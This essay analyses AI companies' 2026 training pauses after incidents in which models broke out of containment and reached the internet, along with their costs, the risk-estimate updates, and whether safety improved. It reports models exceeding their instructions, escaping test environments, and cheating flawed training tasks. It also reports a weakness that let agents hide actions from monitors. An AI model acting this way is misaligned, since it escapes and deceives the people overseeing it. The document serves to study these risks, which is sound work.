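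| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to test safeguards |
| Anthropic, summer | Its own models' break-ins | Riskier reinforcement learning and some hacking tests | Several weeks for the training | New automatic monitors |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model reached the internet during training | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A search for weaknesses, and repairs |
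| OpenAI, 28 September | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | Further work to meet safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard, with no incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Staff moved to safety, security flaws fixed |

The June order is the only restriction in the table that a government imposed. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, and Anthropic shut out all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials knew of a way around the safeguard that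 keeps Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities, The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order shows that the US government can take an AI model off the market the same day it decides to, without a new law. It is weaker evidence that the government could enforce a research pause, because Anthropic remained free to train stronger models throughout, and officials would find it much harder to check what a company does inside its data centres than whether its customers can log in.

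OpenAI's August pause was narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company attributed the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

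Anthropic also stopped only part of its work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a monitor for them. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

### Events since October

OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, although the company did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then made repairs. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has built what it calls an offline world of saved web pages for them to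 practise on.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither group had verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when its pause could end.

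OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still described GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

Anthropic's November delay is the longest stop to training in the table, and the company says it will extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

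The company now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The race models predict much the same behavior, in which a company adopts a shorter wait than the one it thinks everyone should follow.

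### What the pauses cost

Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives a figure only for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That expense continues after training resumes, so it is more a cost of ongoing safety work than of the pause.

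Anthropic has so far given up mainly staff time. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. During the November delay, it has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow. In Gan's models, a pause is most valuable when its resources go to safety research, and both companies used their pauses partly for that.

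The break-even sum gives a rough idea of how much good a delay like Anthropic's would have to do. A one-year pause for the whole industry, including lost growth, had to lower the risk by 0.26 percentage points. If the cost is proportional to the length, a six-week pause would have to lower it by

0.26 × 6/52 = 0.03 points

or about three chances in 10,000. Anthropic's delay costs society less than that because its rivals are still working, but for the same reason it probably also does less to reduce the danger.

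*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, doubts that the delay cost Anthropic much, since the company kept releasing products and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence because index funds had to buy the stock that day, as the author accepts.

The post is stronger on verification, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That gives investors some reassurance, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want inspectors to confirm the delay.

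### What the incidents are evidence of

The break-ins show that current models sometimes go well beyond their instructions and that companies can fail to contain them. Several companies have now reported this about their own products, against their commercial interest. Before July 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have called it speculation.

They are also evidence about safety tests. Anthropic has since written that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". If a pause depends on a test, like the one Amodei proposed in June 2026, and the test misses a fault this serious, development will continue when it ought to stop.

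The incidents provide much less evidence about the risk of extinction. For a break-in to become an existential catastrophe, a model would have to resist correction, gain far more power than any of these models had, and use it in a way that killed or permanently disempowered people. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that its models pursued a narrow task recklessly and may have reasoned their way to the false conclusion that real systems were part of a simulation. A much more capable model could do great damage for similar reasons, but these incidents can't show how likely that is.

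The number of incidents doesn't provide a probability either. The rate of three organisations in 141,000 test runs is low partly because most such tests have no internet connection, which gave the models few chances to misbehave in this way. But the tests also made misbehaviour more likely, because they asked models to hack and left out the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

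### How far to move a risk estimate

Under Bayes' rule, how much the incidents should change someone's risk estimate depends on how likely they were if the feared outcome is coming, compared with how likely they were if it isn't.

Take someone who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 5 percent before July 2026. Suppose they think that break-ins like these had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. The second figure is high because safe and dangerous futures may both pass through a period of careless testing. The new estimate is

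0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7.3 percent

If they had thought the break-ins only 30 percent likely in a safe future, the estimate would rise to 13.6 percent. If they had thought the break-ins equally likely in a safe or a dangerous future, it would stay at 5 percent. People who expected this kind of incident all along therefore have little reason to change their estimate of the larger danger, whether it was high or low.

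The same evidence would raise a superforecaster's estimate from 0.38 percent to 0.57 percent. Both estimates rise by about half, so the two people still disagree nearly as much as before. But the policy effect is larger for the superforecaster, for whom the share of the danger that a one-year pause must remove to break even falls from 68 to 46 percent. For the person who started at 5 percent, it falls only from 5.2 to 3.6 percent.

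Repeating the update for each company would be a mistake because the incidents are not independent. The companies train their models in similar ways, and both Anthropic and Meta traced break-ins to misconfigured tests. Once one company had reported such an incident, the next was less surprising. Four updates of the same size would raise an estimate of 5 percent to 21 percent, which would be justified only if the incidents were independent.

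The companies' reaction is also evidence, and it lowers the estimate. If serious corrective action after a warning were 60 percent likely in a safe future and 45 percent likely in one that ends in catastrophe, the estimate would fall from 7.3 percent to 5.6 percent. These likelihoods are as subjective as the original 5 percent, and someone who thinks the companies' response was mostly for show would have no reason to make this adjustment. The LEAP panel finished its latest forecasts a few weeks before the first disclosures, so surveying the same experts again would show how much their estimates have changed.

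### What makes a company stop

The 2026 pauses show that a single company can stop an important part of its work for weeks and then resume. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited for a law or for its rivals. Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional pledge months before it paused anything in response to the break-ins, so the pledge was evidently not needed for a short pause, though it is unknown whether it would have led to a longer one.

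Almost every restriction followed an incident, a test result or the discovery of a specific fault. Surveys of AI researchers had given a median risk of 5 percent since at least 2023, but no frontier company halted its largest training run in response. This may be partly because a company that finds a fault knows what to repair and roughly when it can resume, which it can't learn from a risk estimate. Anthropic's November delay comes closest to an exception because no incident prompted it, but the company tied the delay to particular improvements in security and alignment rather than to a probability.

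A company that stops only when it finds a fault is still exposed to dangers that have no warning signs. It also tends to restart once it fixes that fault, even if others remain. OpenAI strengthened its containment in August, restarted its large run at the end of the month and had to stop again three weeks later, when another model reached the internet.

These pauses provide little evidence about whether a long moratorium would work. They lasted days or weeks, so no rival had time to overtake the company that stopped, and none of the pauses required companies or countries to trust one another. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That would be longer than the American lead over China, so Lifland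 thinks it would probably need an international agreement.

### Whether anything became safer

OpenAI reported large improvements in the weeks after its August pause. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to attack off-limits systems instead of completing a very hard task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

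OpenAI credits these gains to several long-running research projects, some of which changed Astra's training well before July. It does not claim that the pause caused the gains. The figures compare two different models, and OpenAI ran the tests itself. A model can also do well on a test built around the last failure and still fail in a new way. Within a month, OpenAI was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour.

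Anthropic has better evidence that checking training environments for flaws is safety work that matters. During its freeze in April, it found problems in more than 10 percent of its reinforcement learning environments, including tasks that a model could win by cheating. To test how such tasks affect a model, researchers later trained one on 80 environments with this flaw. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitors. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

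The experiment supports the claim that bad training tasks cause bad behaviour, because the researchers could compare the model before and after training. It doesn't show how much the April repairs helped, since the researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, while a normal training run mixes faulty environments with sound ones. It also doesn't show that Anthropic had to freeze anything to make the repairs, although the company says its checks could no longer keep up with the number of new environments.

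Nobody has reported a measured reduction in catastrophe risk from any of these pauses. A company could at least measure how the safeguards it added during a pause affect a model's behaviour. It could train two small models, one with the safeguards and one without, and let outside evaluators compare them on tests the developers had not seen.
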